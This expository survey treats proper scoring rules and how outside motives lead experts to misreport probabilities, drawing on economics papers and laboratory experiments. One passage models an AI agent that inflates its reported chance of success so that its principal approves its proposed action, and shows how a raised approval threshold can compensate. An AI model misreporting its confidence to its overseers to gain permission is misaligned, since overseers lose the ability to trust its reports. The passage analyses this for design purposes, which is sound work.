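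A channel that knows about the stall can subtract 0.1 from the forecast. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that under the quadratic score, one published constant corrects the forecast for every reader, as long as the reports stay short of certainty. In the cheap talk model, subtracting a known bias only made the geologist add more. Here the meteorologist has no reason to add more than 0.1, because after the correction each extra point still earns the stall 20 cents and lowers the score by as much as before.

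### A bound for motives of unknown shape

For most motives the principal won't know the exact shape of *V*, but may know a limit *L* on how fast it can rise or fall, in dollars per unit of report. The principal also needs to know how sharply the rule punishes a misreport. The curve *G* is *γ-strongly convex* if it pulls away from each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ:

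*G*(*q*) ≥ *G*(*r*) + *g*(*r*) · (*q* − *r*) + (γ/2) · (*q* − *r*)²

The gap between curve and tangent is the cost of misreporting, so a misreport of size *d* costs the expert at least λγ*d*²/2. It gains the expert at most *Ld*. The expert will misreport only if the gain covers the cost, which requires *Ld* ≥ λγ*d*²/2, or

*d* ≤ 2*L*/(λγ)

The quadratic score has γ = 2, so the bound for the umbrella stall is 0.2, twice the actual distortion. The bound is loose because it comes from comparing the expert's best report only with the honest one. The expert also can't gain by moving the best report slightly back towards the belief, and for smooth scores this second comparison halves the bound to *L*/(λγ).

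The principal's loss from the distortion depends on the decision. Suppose an oil company pays a geologist in the same way and gets the same 0.1 exaggeration, but doesn't know to correct for it. A well costs $6 million and returns $10 million if there is oil, so drilling is worthwhile when the chance of oil is above 0.6. The exaggeration changes the decision only if the geologist's actual estimate is between 0.5 and 0.6. The expected loss in that range is at most $1 million, and the average across all sites is $50,000 if all estimates are equally common. Multiplying the payment by ten would cut the exaggeration to 0.01 and the average loss to $500, for at most $900 more in fees, so the company should clearly pay the higher amount.

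That arithmetic depends on a motive of $20. If a confident report were worth $20,000 to the geologist's career, the company would need to multiply the score by $100,000 to keep the exaggeration at 0.1.

### A bonus for crossing a line

Many rewards are lump sums, like the hall owner's $5 to the mayor's forecaster. If a $4 bonus for any forecast of 0.7 or more replaces the umbrella stall, everyone who believes a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 reports exactly 0.7, because lying lowers their expected score by less than $4. Everyone else reports honestly.

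The bound with *L* does not apply here, since the gain jumps and has no finite slope. The earlier bound of √(δ/λ), for a motive worth at most δ dollars in total, does apply and is exact in this case. Because of the square root, shrinking the bonus reduces its reach less than proportionally. A bonus of 4 cents, a hundredth of the size, still draws in everyone within 0.02 of the line, a tenth of the distance.

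A report of 0.7 might come from any belief between 0.5 and 0.7, so a reader who knows about the bonus can't recover the forecaster's belief by subtracting a fixed amount. The reader can work out only an average, which is 0.6 if all those beliefs are equally common. The bonus's effect is visible across many forecasters, since nobody reports anything between 0.5 and 0.7 and many reports are exactly 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma note that a principal with enough similar reporters could detect this cluster with a statistical test, though detection by itself doesn't change anyone's payoff.

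### Raising the bar to allow for exaggeration

The same bunching can be useful to a principal who chooses the threshold. One example is the AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed and is then allowed or refused permission to act. Suppose permission is worth $4 to the agent, in the same units as a quadratic score multiplied by $100, and the principal wants to approve actions with at least a 0.5 chance of success.

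If the principal approves every report of 0.5 or more, agents with beliefs between 0.3 and 0.5 will claim 0.5 and get permission for actions that will probably fail. If the principal raises the threshold to 0.7, agents with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7 will accept a lower expected score to claim 0.7, but agents with beliefs below 0.5 will not, because the loss would outweigh the benefit of approval. The principal then approves exactly the actions it wanted to approve, even though every agent with a belief between 0.5 and 0.7 has made a false report.

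Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper score. They call the right bar the *reserve*, the report at which an agent exactly on the break-even point would lose as much score by pretending as it would gain from permission. For the quadratic score, the reserve is the break-even point plus the square root of the prize divided by λ, here 0.5 + √0.04, or 0.7. The formula is different for other scores. With a break-even point of 0.4 and a prize of 0.09, the quadratic reserve is 0.7, but the reserve for another score in their paper, whose curvature increases with the report, is about 0.62. The reserve doesn't depend on how common each belief is among the agents, so a principal can set it without knowing what kind of agents will apply.

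Any approval rule that sorts agents perfectly must lead all those between the break-even point and the reserve to give the same report, so it can't also get honest reports from all of them. If the chance of approval instead rose in a straight line with the report, every report would shift by the same amount, as with the umbrella stall, and the principal could undo the shift. But approval would then rise gradually with the agent's belief, whereas the principal wants it to jump from never to always at 0.5. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the best rule is therefore never a straight line, provided that permission isn't too valuable, so the false reports result from the principal's own optimisation.

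The chance of approval must rise steeply with the report, but it doesn't have to jump. In the example, it could rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.6 to 1 at a report of 0.7, and the rule would still sort every agent correctly. A slightly gentler slope does little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

The method fails if the agent wants permission too much. Under the quadratic score, an agent that believes 0.5 loses at most $25 by claiming certainty, so no bar is high enough to deter it if permission is worth $50. The principal can still tell the agents apart by approving claims of certainty only half the time, which lowers the expected prize to $25, but then half of the good actions don't go ahead. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss from a false claim of certainty has no limit.

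The principal must also know what permission is worth to the agent. If it set the bar at 0.7 because it thought permission was worth $4, and the true value was $9, agents with beliefs as low as 0.4 would get permission. Lovén and Tarkoma list this requirement among the obstacles to using their result on deployed systems, along with their agent reporting only once and on a single number. They also limit the result to reports that nobody else uses. A doctor who reads an inflated triage score as a probability gets no benefit from the raised bar, and an insurer who uses it to set a premium will charge the wrong amount.

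### Paying off a known motive

The principal could instead charge the agent $4 for each approval, which would leave it nothing to gain from exaggerating. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that wherever raising the bar for approval is feasible, such a charge makes the report honest without improving the decisions. A human expert who receives a fee can usually pay the charge, but Lovén and Tarkoma add that an AI system with no budget, whose rewards come from earlier training, can't.

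The mayor can likewise deduct the hall owner's $5 from the forecaster's score, and Boutilier calls payments of this kind *compensation rules*. The deduction can also depend on the outcome. If the owner pays the forecaster only when the hall is rented and it rains, the mayor deducts the $5 only then.

The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide. The mayor only has to announce the score and promise to deduct the value of whichever decision follows. Keeping the decision rule secret while paying an ordinary score is a weaker remedy. Having to guess the threshold gives the forecaster less reason to exaggerate, but one with a good guess will still exaggerate.

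Deductions make the expert less willing to take part. Suppose the mayor multiplies the score by only $4. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 expects a score payment of $3.16, but the mayor deducts $5 for renting the hall, so the forecaster expects to owe $1.84. Even if the expected payment can't be negative, a forecaster may prefer to say nothing. A forecaster who believes 0.5 expects $3 for reporting it honestly, and the mayor will then use the park. If the mayor would have rented the hall without any forecast, saying nothing is worth $5. To prevent this, the expert's total from an honest report must be at least as large as their gain from their favourite decision.

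Boutilier identifies the cheapest rule that achieves this. It pays the expert only the difference between what they would have gained from their favourite decision and what they gain from the actual one. The mayor would pay the forecaster $5 for every ceremony in the park and nothing for one in the hall. The forecaster then gets $5 whatever the forecast, and so has no reason to lie or to be honest, which makes the rule proper but not strictly proper. The payments are small when the expert's interests are close to the principal's, or when the expert has little at stake. Boutilier suggests that outside consultants often have little at stake.

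This assumes the mayor knows about the $5. If the mayor knows only that the owner pays between $3 and $7, deducting $5 leaves a motive of at most $2 in one direction or the other. Under the quadratic rule, the report must then lie within √(2/100), or about 0.14, of the belief. Boutilier's general version allows uncertainty about every decision. If the principal knows each of the expert's stakes to within δ dollars and deducts, say, the midpoint every time, the expert can gain at most δ by misreporting. The report then lies within √(2δ/*m*) of the belief, where *m* is the minimum curvature of the total payoff.

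The principal can concentrate this curvature where it is most useful. A misreport harms the mayor only if it changes the venue, so the payment needs to be sharply curved near 0.7 and can be nearly flat elsewhere. In general, the payment should curve more where a wrong decision would do more harm than where two decisions are almost equally good. The principal can also use the same bounds to decide which of the expert's interests are worth investigating.

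### Stakes in the event itself

The hall owner pays for a high forecast, whereas a geologist who owns shares in the oil company gains if there is oil, whatever the forecast said. This kind of stake has no effect on what an expert who values every dollar equally will report, because it adds the same amount to the expected total from every report.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) examines what happens when the value of a dollar varies with the outcome. Suppose the geologist believes the chance of oil is 0.6, and a discovery would make the geologist so rich that an extra dollar would be worth only half as much. If the payments for the report are small, the geologist halves the weight on oil from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the weight on no oil at 0.4. The best report is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 3/7, or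 about 0.43.

This geologist hopes for oil but understates the chance of finding it, because the geologist uses the score as insurance and wants it to pay out when the shares don't. A principal who knew about the shares and expected optimism would adjust the reported chance down when it should go up.

Kadane and Winkler compared scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting a probability, lotteries and promissory notes (which pay if the event happens). If an expert has no stake in the event, the lottery method gets an honest answer even when the value of an extra dollar depends on the expert's wealth. A scoring rule then gets one only in the limit as the payments approach zero. When the expert does have a stake, none of the three methods guarantees an honest answer. Paying the geologist in chances of winning a prize doesn't solve the problem, because the prize, like cash, is worth less to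 the geologist after a discovery.

The principal also cannot uncover the problem by offering more bets, as *Identification of misreported beliefs* explains. A geologist who believes the probability of oil is 0.6 and values money half as much after a discovery will make the same choice between any two bets on the oil as one who believes it is 0.43 and values money equally whether or not oil is found, so the principal cannot tell them apart by their choices.

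*Identification of misreported beliefs* offers a partial solution, a way to learn whether a report is too high or too low without finding the true belief. Suppose a party supporter has forecast their candidate's chance of winning, and was paid for the forecast in chances of winning a prize. The experimenter now offers a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails brings only the donation.

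The donation makes a win more likely. Someone who would value the prize more after a win therefore wants the prize and the donation to come together, and picks the first toss. The same person had a reason to overstate the chance of a win, because that raises the odds of getting the prize when it is worth most. Choosing the first toss therefore shows that the person reported a higher chance than they believed, and choosing the second shows that they reported a lower one. Someone who is indifferent between the tosses reported honestly. The extra question reveals the direction of the error but not its size, and it requires an action that everyone agrees would make the event more likely. Such an action would be hard to find for the geologist, because nothing the company does can change whether there is oil in the ground.

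### Experts who can make the forecast come true

A scoring rule can also give an expert a stake in the outcome when they had none before. Suppose a software company pays an employee $100 times the quadratic score of their forecast that a product will ship on time. An employee who believes the chance is 0.6, and reports it, expects $76. If the same employee can secretly make the product late, they can report 0 and collect $100. That report is honest, because the employee believes the product won't ship on time. The strictly proper rule still rewards honest reporting, but it also raises the employee's expected payment by $24 if they sabotage the product.

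Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study this problem in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* and mention the fear that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives nobody a reason to take actions that harm the principal, and they describe all the proper scoring rules with this property.

For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score pays more for failure than for success whenever the report is below one half, so an employee with a low forecast wants the product to fail. The lopsided rule from the solar and wind example removes this incentive. It pays 2*r* − *r*² for success and −*r*² for failure, so success pays 2*r* more, whatever the report. In units of $100, an employee who puts the chance of success at 0.6 expects $36 from leaving the product alone and nothing from wrecking it.

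The remedy becomes expensive when many people make forecasts. Suppose a market pays each trader for the improvement in score over the previous forecast, and an employee honestly lowers the forecast from 0.8 to 0.6. Under either rule the employee loses $12 if the product ships and gains $28 if it doesn't, because the difference between the two rules cancels when the previous forecaster's score is subtracted. The employee is therefore $40 better off if the product fails. To remove the temptation to interfere, the company has to give the employee a separate stake of at least $40 in the product's success, and do something similar for every other pessimist who might be able to interfere. Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with *n* participants costs the principal an amount that grows in proportion to *n*, relative to a mechanism without this protection.

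### When the listeners know the motive

The umbrella stall's customers believed whatever they heard, but listeners who know that an expert has something to sell will adjust for it, and the expert will take that into account. In *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) analyse a prediction market on how bad the coming flu season will be. One of the traders makes vaccines, which a health agency will buy according to the final forecast.

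Their model has two traders who each trade once, under a logarithmic rule. The same logic holds in a simpler version that uses the quadratic score, multiplied by $100. The vaccine maker has evidence that puts the chance of a bad season at either 0.6 or 0.4, and it gains $9 if others believe the evidence points to 0.6. If a report of 0.6 were enough to convince them, a company that believed 0.4 would gain $9 by reporting 0.6 and lose only $4 in score, on average. It would therefore report 0.6 whatever its evidence, so the report would convince nobody.

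A company that believes 0.4 would lose $9 by reporting 0.7 and has nothing to gain, while a company that believes 0.6 would lose only $1. So there is an equilibrium in which the company with strong evidence reports 0.7, the company with weak evidence honestly reports 0.4, and everyone correctly reads 0.7 as 0.6. The false report conveys the company's true belief, which an honest report of 0.6 would have failed to do. Chen and colleagues compare this to a well-known model in which able workers take costly degrees that less able workers wouldn't find worthwhile.

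A revealing equilibrium doesn't always exist. If the gain in this example were above $36, a company with weak evidence would be willing to claim even certainty, and no report could set a company with strong evidence apart. When a revealing equilibrium does exist, there are also equilibria in which the company makes the same report whatever its evidence, because the listeners wouldn't believe a higher one. Chen and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the traders are more likely to settle on a revealing equilibrium, partly because it gives the vaccine maker a better result than many of the others.

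The result also depends on everyone being sure that the motive exists. If the trader might instead be a disinterested scientist, who reports 0.6 only when she believes it, listeners have to take a report of 0.6 seriously. A vaccine maker with weak evidence can then report 0.6 at a cost of $4 and profit from being mistaken for the scientist. Chen and colleagues prove that when the motive is uncertain and large enough, no equilibrium reveals all the information. A trader with a declared conflict of interest may therefore do less damage to a market than one who might or might not have a conflict.

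A manipulator may not care about losing money in the market, in which case the score gives them no incentive to be honest. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a trader who wants only to push the forecast as high as possible. A trader who always claimed to have the strongest possible evidence would soon be ignored, so in equilibrium the manipulator chooses at random among several of the strongest claims. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far any one trade can move the price. This restrains the manipulator, but also an honest trader who has learned something important.

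### Motives that favour honesty

Outside motives can also encourage honesty. If the meteorologist with the umbrella stall felt guilty enough that each percentage point of exaggeration was as bad as losing 12 cents, the net incentive to exaggerate would fall from 20 cents a point to 8, and the exaggeration would fall from 0.1 to 0.04. If the guilt were as bad as losing 20 cents a point or more, the meteorologist would report their exact belief.

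No scoring rule could produce that last result at every belief. A conscience imposes a penalty proportional to the size of the lie, even for small lies, so it can cancel a steady gain completely. It is less effective against a sudden jump in the gain, and the $4 bonus for reporting 0.7 would still attract everyone who believes more than about 0.55.

The mere possibility that someone is honest can also matter, even in a group where no one is. Suppose two geologists have examined a drill core and know that there is oil, but the company cannot check. It asks each of them for the probability of oil and pays each a fee minus the squared difference between their reports. If both care only about money, it is an equilibrium for both to report 1, which is the truth, but also for both to report 0 or any other probability, because the payment depends only on how closely the reports agree.

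Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Epistemological Mechanism Design*, prove that truthful reporting is the only equilibrium under this payment if and only if it is not *common knowledge* that everyone is selfish. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Truthful reporting can therefore be the only equilibrium even if both geologists are selfish and each knows that the other is, as long as this shared knowledge fails at some further level.

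In this model, an honest geologist dislikes lying, however slightly, and so reports slightly closer to the truth than they expect the other geologist to. A selfish geologist who thinks the other might be honest expects a slightly truer report and adjusts their own to match. A selfish geologist who is sure the other is selfish, but thinks the other might suspect them of being honest, does the same. Matsushima and Noda call this a "tail-chasing competition" towards honesty.

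The proof begins by supposing that the lowest report any possible geologist would make is less than 1. An honest geologist can't make this report, because honest geologists always aim above the other's expected report. A selfish geologist matches the other's expected report, which can equal the lowest possible report only if the other is certain to make that report. So a selfish geologist who makes the lowest report must be certain that the other is also selfish and makes the same report. The other must be certain of the same thing, and so on. Selfishness would then be common knowledge, which contradicts the assumption that it isn't.

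The simplest version needs experts who share the same information. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Unique Information Elicitation*, the first version of the work, give an example where it fails because the experts' information differs. If a selfish expert's private evidence doesn't help predict what the honest experts will report, the best way to match them is to state the same number whatever the evidence. *Epistemological Mechanism Design* solves this problem for yes-or-no evidence that tends to agree across experts. Each expert submits a series of numbers. The principal pays experts to keep the first number close to one half, so only an honest expert has a reason to depart from it. The payment for each later number depends on how well it matches the side of one half that the other experts' previous numbers fell on. A small tilt towards honesty in the first round spreads through the later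 ones, and the last number reveals the evidence. Matsushima (2021), in *Honesty and Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions with Asymmetric Information*, extends the approach to more general private information. Matsushima (2022) shows that with three or more fully informed participants, a principal can use it to carry out any rule for basing a collective decision on the facts.

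When honesty appears only far down the chain, the theorem requires each geologist to reason through many layers of what the other thinks, and to trust the other to do the same. The payment also doesn't depend on the outcome, so it will amplify any small motive that the experts share. If a rival company offered two selfish geologists a few cents for lower numbers, each would aim slightly below the other, and by the same reasoning both would end up reporting that there was no oil. Matsushima and Noda accept that people who always lie, or always give a fixed answer, would pull the reports away from the truth. They expect the reports to stay close to the truth only if these motives matter less than honesty does, and they advise the principal to recruit people who have little to do with its purpose.

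## Laboratory experiments with people

Unlike an oil company, an experimenter can choose what a participant should believe. If participants know that 30 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, the honest report for drawing a red ball is 0.3, and the experimenter can see any departure from it. Economists call this an *induced* belief. The experimenter also sets the payment and decides how much participants learn about it. But the payments are a few dollars, and the participants are students who leave after an hour, with no promotions or oil shares that depend on their answers. These experiments can measure how people respond to an incentive they know about, but not how an expert with a large hidden stake would respond.

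Palfrey and Wang (2009) paid people under the linear, quadratic and logarithmic scoring rules to forecast the moves of players in an earlier experiment. The linear rule often produced reports of 0 or 1, as the theory predicts. But reports under the quadratic rule differed from those under the logarithmic rule. Both rules are strictly proper, so people who cared only about their expected score would have given the same reports under either.

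### Paying in chances of a prize

Risk aversion is an obvious possible cause of misreporting, because it pulls reports under a quadratic payment towards one half. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) generalises an old remedy, paying participants in chances of winning a fixed prize.

Suppose the prize is $8 and a participant reports a 0.7 chance that a ball will be red. After the draw, the experimenter calculates the squared error and picks a random number between 0 and 1. The participant wins if the number is larger than the squared error. If the ball is red, the squared error is 0.09 and the chance of winning is 91 percent. If it is blue, the squared error is 0.49 and the chance is 51 percent. These are the quadratic scores from the meteorologist's table, used here as probabilities, so an honest report gives the best overall chance of winning.

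Attitudes to risk do not matter because the participant can receive only $8 or nothing. Even a very cautious person would rather have an 84 percent chance of $8 than an 83 percent chance. Hossain and Okui show that the result also holds under some alternatives to expected utility theory, as long as people can combine the two chances of winning into one. It fails if the participant has a separate stake in the event, which Hossain and Okui think is unlikely when the event is a draw from a laboratory urn.

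Hossain and Okui cite a 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which lottery payments did much worse than cash at making people behave as if they were risk-neutral. In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, however, reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule.

Their participants read the instructions for both rules before using either, which may have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to find. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, therefore gave 120 people in Melbourne one rule at a time and compared the reports each group made under its first rule. Everyone knew how many of the 100 balls in each urn were red. When that number wasn't 50, risk-averse participants' reports differed from the true probability by an average of 0.15 under the quadratic rule and 0.09 under the binarized rule. Risk-neutral and risk-loving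 participants were about equally accurate under both. This pattern fits the theory, but an average error of 0.09 is large given that participants had just been told the number of red balls.

### When participants can see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule's incentives caused people to report honestly. They showed undergraduates in Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, one of which would be selected at random. They told the students the chance that it would be the red urn, such as 8 in 10, and the students had to report that chance. The students reported the chance again after each of two draws from the selected urn. They did this for ten rounds, with a prize of $8. Because the first report in each round required no calculation, Danz and colleagues counted it as false if it differed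 from the stated chance.

Five groups of about 60 people each faced the same payment rule, and all of them read that they could secure "the largest chance of winning the prize by reporting your most-accurate guess". The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment.

| What else participants learned | False reports, all stated chances | False reports, stated chance not 0.5 | Moved towards 0.5, stated chance not 0.5 |
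|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, the chances of winning for any report, and feedback after each round | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Feedback only: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Feedback only: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

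Showing people the incentives made them less truthful. In the fully informed group, 85 percent gave at least one false first report, compared with half of those who learned nothing about the rule. The average false report in the fully informed group was off by 0.167, which is more than a slip of a point or two. Most of the extra false reports were shifts towards one half. Reports that moved towards the nearer end of the scale were also somewhat more common with full information, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

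The pattern was similar for the later reports in each round, which required participants to work out what the drawn balls implied. When the correct answer was well away from both one half and certainty, fully informed participants reported exactly one half 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent for uninformed participants.

A participant who knows that the chance of the red urn is 0.8 and reports 0.7 gives up 5 percentage points of winning if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. Because the red urn is four times as likely, the false report lowers the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 percent, but a participant who does not weight the two changes by their probabilities could mistake it for an improvement. The lost percentage point is worth 8 cents, or about half a cent in advance, since any particular report had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting for payment. The quadratic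 penalty is nearly flat close to the truth, which let the umbrella seller exaggerate with little loss and also makes it hard for participants to learn from their payoffs that honest reporting is best.

Participants' comments suggest that some chose the middle deliberately. One wrote that reporting 50 percent gives "a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". Another attributed this choice to risk aversion, but participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who gave false reports.

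Danz and colleagues use the calculator group to separate the causes of the fully informed group's false reports when the stated chance wasn't 0.5. They attribute about 38 percent of these to the task itself, because people who knew nothing about the incentives made that many errors too. Another 25 percent disappeared when people had a calculator to combine the two chances. The remaining 37 percent came from something else about the incentives, perhaps a wish to have a reasonable chance of winning whichever urn it was.

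The group that received only feedback became less truthful as it learned how the payments worked, which supports the main finding. Its reports give less support to a pull towards the middle of the scale, because in the last two rounds, when the stated chance wasn't one half, 27.5 percent of them had moved towards the nearer end and only 8.7 percent towards the middle.

### A test for mechanisms

Danz and colleagues call a mechanism *behaviorally incentive compatible* if its incentives encourage honesty in the people who actually use it. They propose, as minimum requirements, that telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful, and that most people offered only the payments should choose the one that is best in theory.

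The binarized rule fails the first requirement. To test the second requirement, the experimenters removed any mention of beliefs and offered 162 people a choice of 11 pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair gave one chance of winning if the red ticket counted and another if the blue ticket did. Participants knew that red would count with probability 0.2 in one choice and 0.3 in the other, but nobody told them which pair was best. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, most commonly because they chose a pair with more equal chances. Half of the participants made this error when red had a probability of 0.2.

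The older quadratic rule had similar problems. When the stated chance wasn't one half, 39.2 percent of reports were false among people who saw the incentives, compared with 25.6 percent among people who didn't.

These errors can affect a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on whether men choose to compete more often than women because they are more confident of winning. Men who didn't see the incentives put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did, as the original study would suggest. The gap was 4 points and not statistically significant among participants who saw the incentives. Each group had about 70 people, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. However, a separate study with 263 people and a simpler question also found a large gap in confidence, so the smaller estimate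 is probably the misleading one.

The uninformed group didn't know how the rule worked, so they can't have been responding to its penalties. They were responding to an assurance that honesty paid, and the same assurance might have worked just as well with a flat fee or even the linear rule, under which it would have been untrue. Hiding the details would also keep the penalties from deterring an expert with an outside motive, who has to know roughly how much a lie would reduce their payment. Danz and colleagues describe hiding the incentives as "jarring" and prefer simpler questions with starker rewards, such as asking which outcome is most likely and paying if it happens.

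They also question whether participants hold exact probabilities. *Eliciting beliefs is a difficult task* (2022), a blog post about the experiment, likewise suggests that people may not picture the world in such terms. If someone has only a vague sense that an event is likely, then 0.7 and 0.8 may be equally honest reports, and an incentive that distinguishes between them has no exact belief to reveal. But vagueness can't explain the errors with the urns, because participants had read the exact number.

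### Confusion or preference

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This checked the statistics, since it involved no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, tried to repeat the experiment at a conference with questions about the UK National Lottery, but only 8 of a planned 140 people took part.

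A more informative study, *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022), applied the information test to another popular method, the *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*. The participant reports the probability of an event, say 0.6, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.6 or lower, the participant receives a bet that pays if the event happens. If it is higher, the participant receives a lottery whose chance of paying equals the number. Participants who report their actual belief therefore get the lottery exactly when they think it is more likely to pay than the bet.

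Sun ran the test online with 99 people, and those who saw the full explanation again gave more false reports than the uninformed group, who got only the simple assurance. Sun then tested the informed group with four questions about the incentives. Those who got at least one wrong gave false reports 23 percentage points more often than the uninformed group. Those who got all four right were about as truthful as the uninformed group, but no more so. Sun concludes that the explanation does harm by confusing people. But careful people may be more likely both to pass a quiz and to copy a number correctly, so the comparison doesn't prove that better teaching would solve the problem.

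Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

### Scored payment against a flat fee

All the groups in those experiments earned money for accuracy, whether or not they knew how the payment was calculated. Other experiments have compared payment by a scoring rule with a flat fee.

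Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, randomly assigned 470 American online workers to one of three payment methods: a flat fee of 20 cents per report, the binarized rule, or the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The last two paid slightly more on average. The workers first reported the chances of physical events such as die rolls. They then reported how likely statements about history and politics were to be true, and how well other people would do on the same statements.

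For the die rolls and similar events, average accuracy was the same under all three methods, although scoring helped participants with less education. The methods differed more on questions whose answers could not be calculated. More people reported exactly 50 percent under the flat fee, and the fewest did so under the binarized rule. People who moved away from 50 percent under the binarized rule were also more likely to move in the right direction. Burdea and Woon suggest that scoring works mainly by getting people to make the effort to form a belief, and that preventing dishonesty may matter less. In the theory, scoring gives people a reason to gather information, and here it would give them a reason to think through information they already have.

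*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking people for a probability. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, though by less. Both took more time and effort than simply asking. People who were good at reasoning about probability made smaller errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, but not under the binarized rule. This fits Sun's finding that understanding removes most of the harm from the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, and Danz and colleagues' finding that a calculator removes only some of the harm from the binarized rule.

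Researchers also disagree about what earlier laboratory studies found. Danz and colleagues cite several in which paying for accuracy worked better than not paying. Burdea and Woon read the literature as showing that scored reports better predict what participants do next but are no closer to the objective truth. Both readings may be right, since the studies use different measures of success.

When a question has a known answer, participants paid a flat fee have little to think about and nothing to gain from lying, so the flat fee unsurprisingly does well. These results give an experimenter a good reason to choose the simpler method. But an oil company can't use them to decide whether to pay its geologists a flat fee, because none of the participants had a reason to mislead anyone.

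### Hedging between a forecast and a game

Experimenters sometimes accidentally give people a reason to misreport by paying them both for a decision and for a related forecast. Suppose a participant earns $10 in a game if a partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, and can earn more by forecasting whether the partner will cooperate. A cautious participant may understate the chance of cooperation, so that the forecast pays well if the game pays nothing. This is *hedging*, as in the case of the geologist with oil shares. Experimenters can prevent it by paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random afterwards, because the forecast payment then can't make up for earning nothing in the game.

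Paying for forecasts can also change how people play. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes a repeated-game experiment in which Rutström and Wilcox (2009) found that people chose different moves when they were paid for their forecasts than when they weren't. The paper suggests that the payment may have changed how participants thought about the game more than it changed what they stood to gain, so the result isn't necessarily evidence of hedging.

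The same paper proposes telling participants that they will do best by treating each task separately. An experimenter can honestly say this only if the payments make it true, so they have to work out the theory first, even if participants never see the formula. Danz and colleagues' results suggest that such a plain assurance may work better than a full explanation.

### Predicting a die roll that nobody will check

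Hao and Houser (2011), in *Honest Lies*, gave participants a much more obvious opportunity to profit from a false forecast. Each person assigned probabilities to the four sides of a fair four-sided die and handed the prediction to the experimenter on paper. The instructions allowed people to play hunches. A quadratic rule then paid for accuracy:

| Prediction | Payment if the favoured side comes up | Payment otherwise |
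|---|---|---|
| 25% on every side | $15.63 | $15.63 |
| 40% on one side, 20% on each of the others | $19 | $14 |
| 100% on one side | $25 | $0 |

In the control group, the experimenter checked the roll. In the other group, participants rolled the die alone and wrote down the result of their first roll. They knew this before they made their predictions. Anyone who cared only about money could predict a 3 with certainty, claim to have rolled a 3 and collect $25. The quadratic rule is strictly proper for an outcome the principal can observe, but here the payment depended on whatever the participant wrote.

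The two stages distinguish participants who want to be honest from those who only want to look honest. The experimenter sees the prediction, and a prediction of 100 percent looks like a plan to cheat, so both kinds of participant will make a moderate one. Only the participant sees the roll, so nobody can prove that any one person lied about it. Those who care only about appearances will then claim the best-paying side, while those who care about being honest will report the actual roll.

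In the control group, 69 of 70 people put no more than 50 percent on any side, so Hao and Houser treated 50 percent as the upper limit for an honest-looking prediction. Almost everyone in the group that rolled in private passed up the chance to collect $25 for certain. In that group, 95 percent stayed within the same limit, and their predictions followed the same distribution as the control group's.

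Many participants then lied about the roll. By chance, about 30 percent of the private rolls should have landed on the side that paid most, but participants claimed that side 71 percent of the time. The control group claimed it 36 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

Hao and Houser estimate that 44 percent of participants told the truth about their roll. This estimate covers the 52 people whose payment depended on the result and excludes 24 who had put 25 percent on every side and had nothing to gain by lying. A rough calculation gives a similar honest share of about 41 percent, based on the 71 percent who claimed the best side. It assumes that every liar claimed that side and that 30 percent of honest people rolled it by luck. A model in which liars claim only the next-best payment fits the data almost as well, and gives an honest share of 34 percent.

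The 95 percent includes people who were honest throughout, so not all of them were keeping up a pretence. The best evidence that people cared about appearances comes from participants who made moderate predictions and then claimed the best-paying side. They gave up about $6 each, roughly a quarter of the maximum payment. Alternatively, some may not have thought of cheating until they were alone with the die, although the instructions stated repeatedly that the roll would be private.

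*Perceptions, Intentions, and Cheating* (Hao and Houser, 2013), a later version of the work, supports the explanation based on appearances. People cheated less when they had to reveal in advance a possible intention to cheat. Independent evaluators were also more likely to see the same act as dishonest when the person could have planned it.

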